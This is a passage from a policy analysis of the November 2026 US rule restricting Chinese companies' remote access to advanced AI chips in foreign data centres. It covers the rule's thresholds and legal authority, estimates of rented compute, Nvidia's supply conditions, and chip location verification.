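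A more general bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS explicit power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law when WilmerHale published its analysis on 18 November. If it isn't enacted before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

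BIS acted without the new statute. On 16 November 2026 it filed an "interim final rule", which binds companies while the agency is still collecting comments. Unusually, BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. The rule took effect on publication on 19 November, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A 90-day delay applies only to data centres that already had customers of the kind the rule restricts, not to the whole rule, as some press reports said.

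The main provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. It requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips or servers to a data centre abroad if the shipper knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to restricted companies. Total processing performance (TPP) is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, and 758 Nvidia H100s exceed the threshold. BIS decides on applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions don't apply.

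The restriction covers any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and 19 others. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Iraq, Lebanon, Cambodia and Haiti in the group, so the rule also applies to a Lebanese bank, though few companies in Lebanon would rent this much compute. A Chinese company's subsidiary is covered wherever it is. It is less clear whether the rule covers a company that moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore but keeps its Chinese owners. The data centre has to check for "direct or indirect ownership or control", and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this seems to stretch the meaning of "ultimate parent".

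The 12 million threshold applies to capacity at one site or across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their workloads as a single system. A provider therefore can't avoid the rule by splitting 1,000 H100s evenly between two linked data centers. The rule also appears to combine the capacity of all restricted customers, so ten Chinese companies that each rent 80 H100s from one site would together exceed the threshold, although each is far below it alone.

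In export law, "knowledge" of a forbidden use includes awareness that one is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking questions. It has to find out how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them, and be able to show BIS the answers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

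The checks also extend to the customers' own customers. According to Holland & Knight, BIS intends the rule to cover a data centre whose customer trains AI models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to such a company. If the Brazilian company were using its 4,000 GPUs in Malaysia to train a model for a Chinese client, the site would be well over the limit. The part about providing models is so broad that, read literally, it could include a Brazilian developer that sells chatbot access to a Chinese-owned factory in São Paulo. It isn't clear how much of that developer's compute would count towards the 12 million.

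The rule can apply to chips that are already abroad, even if they don't move. Suppose the French provider imported its GPUs for European customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. BIS treats this change of use as an in-country transfer, and whoever makes the transfer needs a licence, even if it is an operator that had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers that ship without a licence now have to tell the recipient about this duty. The rule also covers servers that a Taiwanese company builds with American chips, because BIS has ruled out the usual allowance for foreign goods with a small share of US content.

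An exception covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for users of online shops and social media, because BIS considers them less of a threat. The data centre's capacity for the restricted customer must serve only such systems, and whoever relies on the exception must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. A Chinese video app could therefore rent thousands of GPUs to choose which clips to show its users, but not to generate them. To enforce this limit, a provider would have to know what its customer's software does, which it often can't see under IaaS.

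### What 12 million TPP amounts to

TPP is a chip's peak number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits the chip is half as fast, but the numbers are twice as long, so the TPP is the same. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group.

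BIS did not translate the threshold into hardware, so the National Law Review made its own estimates from the manufacturers' figures:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

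This is a low limit for AI training. At the 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 758 H100s would do about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days and cost about $3.3 million to rent. They would need about two years to match the estimated training compute of GPT-4, released in 2023, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The chips alone would use about half a megawatt, whereas in May 2025 BIS had advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Even the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s.

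TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long the customer uses the chips. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for a year without putting the site over the limit, and get nearly four times as much computation as 758 H100s would provide in 90 days. A running total like the one Egan and Heim proposed is better for catching a long training run, but BIS's measure is easier to check from an order form.

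A limit based on TPP also restricts some newer chips more than their training performance justifies. The B300 has 1.5 times the TPP of the B200 because it is faster at 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mostly to run finished models. The two chips are about equally fast at the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic more common in training, so a customer just below the threshold gets about a third less training capacity with B300s than with B200s.

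### How foreign operators become enforcers

BIS has few officers abroad and can't inspect every data centre, so it relies on the operators' need for more chips. When the French provider orders its next thousand GPUs, the server maker has to ask how it checks its customers and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. The provider then has to ask its customers, including companies that resell its capacity. If the provider refuses to answer, the server maker can't safely ship without a licence. Most operators in Malaysia are bound by confidentiality agreements, and they can lose their supply of chips if those agreements keep them from answering.

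A provider that found a Chinese company renting 1,000 of its H100s could apply for a licence, end the contract or, if it had no other restricted customers, cut the company's quota to 757 chips. The contract may not allow a cut, though. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the information or protection they need. A provider could therefore face a claim from its customer for cutting the service and a US penalty for continuing it. Most providers would probably rather pay damages to one customer than lose access to American chips.

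Unlike the 2024 proposal on customer identification, section 744.24 covers independent foreign providers. It also has no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad, so Amazon would need a licence to serve a large Chinese customer from Singapore. BIS can also notify a company that it needs a licence to send particular items to a particular person or place. If it notified Nvidia that it needed a licence to supply one data centre in Malaysia, it could interrupt that site's supply without changing the rules for anyone else.

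Under the rule, suppliers and operators keep most of the information about who uses foreign data centres and must produce it when BIS asks, so BIS has no complete register of users. It depends on thousands of private judgements about ownership and use, and the companies making them have reason to be cautious. A provider may decide that serving a small company with one Chinese investor isn't worth the trouble, even if the rule allows it. Banks applying sanctions similarly turn away some customers they could legally serve.

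Data centres that already supplied restricted companies above the threshold must obtain a licence, not merely apply for one, by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". It isn't clear exactly which sites this covers or what a licence would authorise. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition continued service would violate. This seems difficult to identify because a provider that keeps serving the same customer with the same chips exports nothing by doing so and doesn't change how they are used. BIS can still threaten to restrict the provider's next shipment, which may be enough to make it comply, though a provider that expects to buy no more American chips has less reason to do so.

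### Five countries, the UAE and a warning to hosts

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips sent to, or transferred within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers the risk that chips will be diverted from these countries unacceptably high, and the commerce secretary can add countries to the list. The requirement applies regardless of who will rent the chips, so the French provider would need a licence for more GPUs in Malaysia even if all its customers were Brazilian. If the Brazilian company bought GPUs to install in Brazil, its supplier would need a licence too.

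Chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, as long as the supplier reports the shipments every month. Each report must name the parties, their ultimate parents and any further users, and list the products, quantities and TPP, according to the National Law Review. For other buyers, BIS will consider how well the country's own export controls work and how closely its government cooperates with US enforcement, so a Malaysian company's chances of getting chips depend partly on what its government does.

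The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over French or Malaysian competitors in these countries, since they can expand without waiting for a licence. The exemption may also increase the share of local compute that the US government can reach through American providers. The advantage may not last, because the president has recently spoken of restricting data centres that American companies run abroad, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. It is unclear whether this will become policy.

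Holland & Knight describe a licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. Every party to the transaction therefore needs approval, whereas in Malaysia an American parent company is enough for the exemption. G42, which for now has licence-free access to advanced chips, is presumably among the approved entities.

BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) lists import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export-control system as possible responses. BIS could also put foreign companies involved in the evasion on the Entity List or temporarily forbid exports to them. Import restrictions could do the most damage, because they could hurt exporters that have nothing to do with AI. Protecting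 a few data centres would hardly be worth that risk for a country such as Malaysia, which sells a lot of electronics to the United States.

### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises BIS to regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction, and to restrict them for particular end uses. An unrelated BIS rule, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), summarises the Act as also allowing "any other action necessary" to carry it out that other law doesn't prohibit. BIS calls section 744.24 "a logical extension of existing controls", and can argue that it is an ordinary end-use control because it regulates what happens to American chips.

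WilmerHale doubts that the Act goes that far. To the extent that the rule requires a licence for computing capacity itself, it regulates a service that a foreign company provides to a foreign customer, using machines that do not move. BIS had long advised that its rules did not cover this service. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the additional power. Congress described that bill as an expansion of authority, which also weakens BIS's claim, because BIS would not have needed the bill if it already had the authority.

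BIS's legal authority seems strongest for new shipments, because the exporter is sending a physical chip abroad and BIS has long been able to refuse a licence based on how the buyer will use an item. Its authority is weaker for chips already abroad, where BIS has to treat a new rental contract as a transfer of the chip. BIS defines a transfer to include a change of end use, but a court would have to accept that a chip's end use changes when a new customer starts using it remotely. The requirement that existing suppliers obtain a licence within 90 days looks weakest, because there may be no change of use to license.

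A court could take years to decide. Since 2024, American courts have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute, which should help a challenger. But the 2018 Act exempts BIS's decisions from the usual procedure for challenging a regulation in court. A company could still argue that BIS had exceeded its powers altogether, or raise the point in its defence if BIS penalised it. Either way, it would be opposing the agency that decides on its licences. A new statute would settle most of the question for the future.

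### The claim that much of this was already illegal

BIS also claims that the October 2023 rule covered some remote access from the start. In its reading, chips go abroad "for an entity" in China if that entity directly or indirectly bought them, or if it is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data centre. "Primary" means more than 50% of total compute. Under this reading, if a site in Malaysia received 4,000 GPUs for a Chinese customer that rented 2,100 of them, the shipment would have needed a licence. If the customer rented 1,900, its share would have been too small for the shipment to need a licence on this ground, though 1,900 H100s are far above the new threshold. The older test appears to have no minimum size, so it could also apply to a small site with a single Chinese tenant.

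BIS advises companies that broke the 2023 rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and the National Law Review openly mocks them. The 2023 rule didn't state that it covered rented compute, and BIS's advice from 2009 and 2014 suggested that such services weren't restricted. In 2025, when the administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS also said it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited the supply of these services to China.

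BIS's reading has some support in the wording. A supplier that builds an entire data centre to one Chinese company's order is plausibly shipping the chips "for" that company, even if someone else owns them on paper. But US law generally requires the government to give people fair warning of what a rule forbids before punishing them. Penalties for an ordinary rental contract from 2024 would be hard to defend, because the company could show a court the old advice and BIS's 2023 request for comments on IaaS. BIS would have a better case against a company that used a rental contract to hide a purchase by a Chinese buyer.

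Even a weak claim creates a difficult choice for companies, because reporting a past deal can reduce a penalty but means admitting to a violation they may have good grounds to deny. The government normally has five years to bring a civil case, so most deals made since the 2023 rule took effect are still open to investigation. A provider that wants new licences from BIS may feel it has to disclose past deals anyway.

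### Data centres inside the United States

Section 744.24 doesn't apply to data centres in the United States. It restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and the National Law Review points out that moving a chip from a US warehouse to a building in Virginia is none of these. So under this rule, a provider would need a licence to let a Chinese company rent 758 H100s in Malaysia, but not to let it rent 10,000 in Virginia. Other US law would still forbid the provider to serve sanctioned customers or support Chinese military intelligence.

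The US government has more control over a data centre in Virginia than over one in Malaysia. In Virginia, it can get a warrant for the stored data, question the staff and, with a suitable legal basis, order the provider to close the account. Those powers help little if nobody has recognised the customer, and the customer checks that BIS proposed in 2024 are not in force. The Remote Access Security Act would probably close the gap, because it concerns foreign access to US-controlled items over a network and doesn't appear to depend on where the chips are.

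## What have the restrictions done to Chinese companies' computing abroad?

When the US rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, Chinese companies were renting compute abroad equivalent to about a million H100s. Nobody had tried to cut off that much rented compute before. Within two weeks, Chinese companies had lost most of their opportunities to rent more, but there is little evidence yet that anyone has switched off the compute they were already renting.

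### How much they were renting

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published the most widely quoted estimate of China's AI compute in October 2026. It counted four sources: chips made in China, legal imports, smuggled chips and remote access to foreign clouds. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site, gives the totals in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. China had 4.6 million, about 1 million of them rented abroad. IFP expected 8.8 million by the end of 2027, 2.8 million of them rented, so rented chips would have supplied more than two fifths of the growth. Remote access made up 24% of the 2026 total and smuggled chips 22%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*.

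These figures are rough, because cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers and smugglers hide what they sell. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, puts the rented share of China's total compute at about a fifth in November 2026. In April, ChinaTalk had put it at more than a third. Chinese companies rented more compute between those dates, so the lower figure must come from ChinaTalk's new model of China's total. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, argued in May that renting even a modest share of US cloud compute could be adding over 60% to China's own, which would put the rented share of the total at 38% or more.

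Smuggling adds to the uncertainty about the rented share. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. At the upper bound of its range, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled, and the rented share would be smaller. Given all these estimates, the rented share seems to be between a fifth and somewhat over a third.

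Rented compute matters more for training than its share suggests, because it comes from much larger clusters than most of those in China. ChinaTalk estimates that it makes up a third of the compute that Chinese companies can use to train their most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote in May that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips they used remotely in Southeast Asia. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. If so, the companies must have rented or smuggled the chips, because Nvidia can't sell them to China.

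### A few large sites and a cancelled lease

Much of the rented compute that researchers can identify is in very few places. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data to find foreign sites with probable Chinese tenants, and about 94% of the compute at those sites is in three data centres in Johor, Malaysia. DayOne runs two of them and Bridge Data Centres runs the third. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam. Between January and October 2026, the Johor and Batam sites added about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Small sites are harder to spot, so the true concentration is probably lower. Even so, US officials could reach a large part of China's rented compute by dealing with three or four operators.

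The largest known lease, between Tencent and Oracle, ended before the rule existed. On 30 September the Financial Times reported that Tencent had agreed to rent about 100,000 advanced chips from Oracle for five years, spread over several data centres in Southeast Asia. The contract was worth about $7 billion, with about 30% due at the start, according to Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026). Neither company confirmed the deal or named the chips. The lease would have added about a tenth to the computing power Chinese companies rented abroad if the chips were H100s, or about a fifth if they were B200s.

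The chips are hard to identify from the price. Spread over five years, $7 billion comes to about $1.60 per chip-hour, a third below the $2.35 that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in August for a one-year H100 contract. A long lease of newer chips could cost that little if Oracle gave a large discount.

In early November the Financial Times reported that Oracle had cancelled the lease after US officials told the company of their concerns. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Oracle scraps US$7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent, FT Says*. If the account is right, Washington stopped the largest known deal of this kind by raising concerns with the provider, about two weeks before it issued a rule. This worked because Oracle is an American company with many other interests in Washington. A French or Malaysian provider might have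 asked for a legal basis before cancelling.

Oracle refused Tencent new capacity but did not cut off anyone's existing access. When the Tencent deal collapsed, ByteDance and Alibaba still had large contracts with American providers. Oracle was one of ByteDance's main suppliers in Asia, with several data centres in Malaysia. Tencent had reportedly been renting B200 chips near Osaka since December 2025.

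ByteDance and Alibaba also tried to own chips abroad. According to a disclosure by the House of Representatives on 19 November, they had applied for licences to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Those chips would have roughly doubled the compute available to Chinese companies abroad. BIS returned all the applications without action, meaning it neither approved nor formally refused them. No licence decision under the new remote-access rule appears to be public yet.

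### Nvidia's own conditions

Nvidia had begun to restrict its customers before the government did. On 3 November the Financial Times reported that the company was telling cloud providers to do at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese customers. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) relays that Nvidia had been telling providers this verbally since the summer and that the rule applied to future deals worldwide. The accounts differ on whether Nvidia measures the 51% by revenue or computing capacity, which could matter to a provider whose Chinese customers pay more per chip than its other customers.

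The threshold makes more sense as legal protection for Nvidia than as a way to keep its chips from Chinese developers, since a provider with 100,000 GPUs could still rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies. Under BIS's reading of the October 2023 rule, a shipment needed a licence if one Chinese company would use more than half of a data centre's compute. A provider that rents most of its compute to non-Chinese customers would usually stay under that limit, although the limit applies to a single customer's use of a single site.

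After the rule took effect, the reported conditions became much stricter. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that Nvidia's distributors had told customers they would not sell to any company that rents any amount of compute to Chinese businesses. The newspaper gives no source for this claim and no statement by Nvidia supports it, so it deserves less weight than the rest. On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Reuters repeated this report, without a response from Nvidia, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times).

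The table applies each condition to a provider that has 4,000 H100s at one site in Malaysia and no other sites.

| Condition | Who reported or issued it | What the provider can rent to Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| At least 51% non-Chinese business | Financial Times, 3 November | Up to 1,960 H100s |
| US rule on remote access | BIS, in force since 19 November | Up to 757 H100s without a licence |
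| No sales to clouds with any Chinese customer | Korea JoongAng Daily, late November | None, if the provider wants more chips |
| No server shipments to four countries | Financial Times, 26 November | Unchanged, but the provider gets no new Nvidia servers for any customer |

If the last report is accurate, the French provider in Malaysia can't expand even if all its customers are Brazilian and it has a US licence. Nvidia may only be pausing while its lawyers work out what the rule requires. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that the company also told the press it was "no longer shipping" chips including the H200 to China, although the US government had approved some of those sales.

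Nvidia can afford this caution at present. It forecasts fourth-quarter revenue of $130 billion, not counting any data-centre sales to China. Son In-jun, an analyst at Eugene Investment & Securities, told Korea JoongAng Daily that North American cloud companies are short of compute and could buy much of what Nvidia no longer sends elsewhere. If supply exceeded demand, refusing a customer in Johor would cost Nvidia far more.

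Nvidia's record is another reason to doubt that it would have acted without pressure. CBS News and the research group C4ADS found that two of its American partners belong to Chinese companies. One, RiCloud AI, agreed to lease 300 servers with B300 chips to what CBS called a small whisky importer in Taiwan. Such servers normally hold eight chips each, so the importer would have had about 2,400 B300s. The new rule, which counts a B300 as more than three H100s, lets restricted customers rent only 222 B300s at one site without a licence. The other partner, Aivres, held Nvidia's highest partner status although its owner, the server maker Inspur, is on a US trade blacklist. Aivres built servers worth about $3 billion that went to data centres in Southeast Asia, where the cloud companies Megaspeed and Aolani rented them to customers such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

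Nvidia's stance may also change with its management. According to ChinaTalk, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over a scandal involving a former Megaspeed executive, and the board soon reinstated him under pressure from President Trump. Huang has long argued for selling more chips to China. Part of the tightening doesn't depend on him, because the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on the Entity List on 23 November.

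### What companies have said, and what their staff have said anonymously

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training timelines of Tencent's next models. He said companies had less advanced compute to work with regardless of when they had started leasing abroad. A day later, Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres outside China and said it was still assessing the consequences.

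These statements are better evidence than an anonymous tip because investors can hold both companies to them, but they are also forecasts. Lau spoke the day before the rule took effect, and Tencent had already lost the Oracle lease for a different reason. Neither company said how much compute it had lost. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and compute services still rose 53% in the July–September quarter, mostly from customers in China.

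The more specific reports come from sources Reuters did not name. Z.AI, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its flagship model GLM-5.5 in November and did not. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. Z.AI had hoped to finish training by the end of the year, and the source thought the new restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The restrictions may therefore lengthen the delay, but they can't explain why the model missed its November release.

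Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, seems more exposed because it rents the compute for its training and prefers foreign providers. It normally leaves about six months between major releases. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that the company expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its compute abroad, and that capacity in China could not make up for the loss. The next flagship, Kimi K4, might then come out around the middle of 2027. Moonshot had not lost all its compute abroad when the source spoke.

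The evidence that Moonshot has lost new capacity is firmer. The Information reported that the company had abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Moonshot declined to comment. The deal must have been well over the new rule's licensing threshold of 334 B200s, since $150 million would rent about 860 of them even at $4 per chip-hour over five years.

These cancellations have hurt the providers too. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Bloomberg report that Asian data centres which had counted on Chinese customers now have spare compute. The cancellations should lower rents in Johor and raise prices inside China. The price gap was already wide before the rule. In October a rack of Nvidia B300s cost about $600,000 outside China and $2.8 million inside it, according to Udinmwen. A smuggler could earn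 more than $2 million on a single rack, and the loss of rented compute must have made Chinese buyers keener.

It is too early to tell from this evidence how far Chinese models will fall behind. Tom's Hardware suggests that their lag may grow from the current three to six months to nine months, but it attributes much of the increase to safeguards against distillation. The models now in the rankings also finished training before the rule existed. Less compute does not translate directly into a longer lag. IFP found that the United States had about 16 times as much compute for training as China, but the best Chinese models were only about six and a half months behind.

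ChinaTalk therefore estimates only how much later Chinese companies will reach a given amount of compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. In its model, every 10% of China's rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028. If the effect is proportional, the rule would have to stop somewhat more than half of the rented compute to cause the six-month delay in the article's title.

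Whether the rule stops that much depends heavily on the exception for systems that recommend content. Chris McGuire, quoted by ChinaTalk, said that a broad reading would make the exception "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through." DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a short-video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. If BIS accepted that most of this compute only chooses which videos to show, the two largest sites in Johor could continue almost as before.

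The rule's effect will be clearer after 17 February 2027, the deadline for operators that already served large Chinese customers to have their licences. If DayOne and Oracle keep serving ByteDance without a licence after that date and still receive new chips, the rule will have had little effect on the compute that Chinese companies were already using.

### Where the companies are looking instead

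Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent compute in Europe, according to CNBC and a separate Reuters source. Europe is attractive because the rule doesn't require a licence for every shipment there, as it does for Malaysia, and Nvidia is not reported to have stopped its deliveries. But the limit of 757 H100s per site applies there too. Moonshot could rent small clusters from several unconnected providers to answer its customers' requests, but it would struggle to train a large model that way.

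A Chinese company could also rent computing power in Virginia, because the rule doesn't prohibit it. ChinaTalk expects BIS to close that gap. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that Chinese companies have also preferred third countries because the US government has more legal and practical means of gathering intelligence on them in the United States.

Legal purchases offer little relief for now. BIS can license sales of H200s to China, but Nvidia isn't shipping the chips.

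The remaining option is Chinese hardware. Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's CUDA platform to CANN, the equivalent for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei says its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, will be available in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. Alibaba has the Zhenwu V900, which its chief executive called the most powerful AI chip in China.

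Chinese officials were pushing companies to support Chinese chips before the rule. Senior officials from Guangdong province, where Tencent has its headquarters, visited the company to ask for this support, according to a Financial Times report cited by Infobae. Beijing could also retaliate against the United States. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, writes in *Recursive Self-Denial* that Washington will probably enforce the controls only halfway, partly because of concern about retaliation.

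### Does a cut-off speed up China's own chips?

The main objection to the restrictions is that they give China a reason to end its dependence on American chips. David Shin of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses expects them to put pressure on China in the short term and speed up its drive for self-sufficiency. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, thanked President Trump in an interview with The Times and said it was only a "matter of time" before Huawei overtook the United States. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that America has more influence over a China that depends on its chips.

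Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, disagrees. He told the Wall Street Journal that the new rule is "a pretty big shift" if the government enforces it even half-heartedly.

Production figures support Miller for the next few years. The Hudson Institute cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will make between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, about 1% to 2% of the American total. A B300 does the training work of about 2.3 H100s, so Huawei's output would equal roughly 140,000 to 370,000 H100s. At that rate, Huawei would need roughly three to seven years to replace the million or so that Chinese companies rented abroad. Huawei will surely raise its output, and other Chinese companies make chips too, so replacing them should take less time. IFP has urged Washington to tighten the controls, which is a reason to check its numbers against others. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's output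 is small, with the computing power of its chips this year at less than 4% of what Nvidia ships.

The restrictions would help Huawei quickly only if a lack of customers were holding it back. Epoch AI thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Another order from Moonshot may help finance a factory to make more memory, but it doesn't increase the supply by itself. Huawei already spends more than $27 billion a year on research and development. According to Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Huawei's showpiece data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has roughly 7% of the computing power of the largest American one and will probably remain far behind until at least 2028.

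The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to obtain chips of their own design. It stopped foreign chip factories from certifying for themselves that a Chinese customer's design needed no licence. TSMC and Samsung have since begun to pause shipments to companies including ByteDance and Baidu, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk. Those companies will have to look for capacity in Chinese factories. This may eventually strengthen the factories, but it leaves fewer chips in the meantime.

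Rhodium Group has modelled how these effects might balance out. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. In one scenario, Washington enforces the controls strictly, acts against smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. In the other, it strikes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent from the large American cloud companies, much as Egan and Heim recommended in 2023. Under strict enforcement the American lead doubles from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 the result depends mostly on Chinese chip production:

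| American lead in compute by 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American clouds | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in both columns. But each column assumes that Chinese production grows at the same pace whatever Washington does, and the objection is that strict enforcement would speed it up. If strict enforcement turned slow growth into fast growth, the US lead in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as with rentals and slow growth. The United States would have had a larger lead until then, but would have lost the rental income and the insight into what Chinese companies were doing. Strict enforcement would therefore produce a smaller lead in 2030 only if it had a very large effect on Chinese production.

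Nobody can measure the restrictions' effect on China's self-sufficiency in chips after a few weeks, because a chip factory takes years to build and China was already funding self-sufficiency before November. The more immediate risk for the United States is that Chinese developers will move their software off Nvidia's chips. They have stayed with Nvidia partly because they wrote their programs for its chips. If DeepSeek and Moonshot now spend a year rewriting those programs for Huawei's chips, they will have less reason to return to Nvidia even if the United States relaxes the rule.

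## Can the chips themselves enforce a cut-off?

A provider can cut off a customer only while its own administrators run the machines. If Malaysia seized the French provider's data centre and reset the machines, it could use the GPUs. To prevent that, the control would have to be built into the chip.

Engineers and lawmakers have proposed three mechanisms. Location verification shows roughly where a chip is, usage reporting shows how it is running, and licensing makes it stop or slow down unless it keeps receiving permission. Software for location checks and usage reports already exists, but no AI chip on sale is known to need a renewable licence to run.

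### Location verification

The usual design measures how quickly a chip answers. A trusted organisation sets up "landmark" servers in known places. A landmark sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the landmark checks the signature and records how long the answer took. Because the number is random, the owner can't prepare the answer in advance. The signature shows that the answer came from that chip.

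Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark receives the chip's reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. A circle of that radius around Singapore includes Johor but no part of mainland China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. The chip's owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. Radio travels up to one and a half times as fast as light in fibre, so a cautious verifier would allow 1,500 kilometres for a 10-millisecond reply. With several landmarks, the chip must be in the area where their circles overlap.

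Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the timing method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not neighbouring data centres in Johor. GPS is more precise, but smugglers can fake its signals and data centre walls often block them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that a software-only version of the timing method is feasible and fairly cheap.

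Signed replies can also help expose replica servers, which US prosecutors allege smugglers used to deceive inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). A replica has no valid key, so it couldn't answer a landmark. But a real chip in a shipping crate can't answer either, so IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using the timing check as a first alarm and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

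Location verification does little about a seizure, because the GPUs in a seized Malaysian data centre would still be in Malaysia. It also doesn't show who is renting a chip.

### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can and can't do

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence combines usage reporting with a form of location check. According to NVIDIA (2026), the operator installs a small software agent on each server, which reports the GPUs' usage, power draw, temperature and faults to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it does. The service also offers attestation, in which a chip uses its secret key to prove that it is genuine and runs approved firmware (its built-in software).

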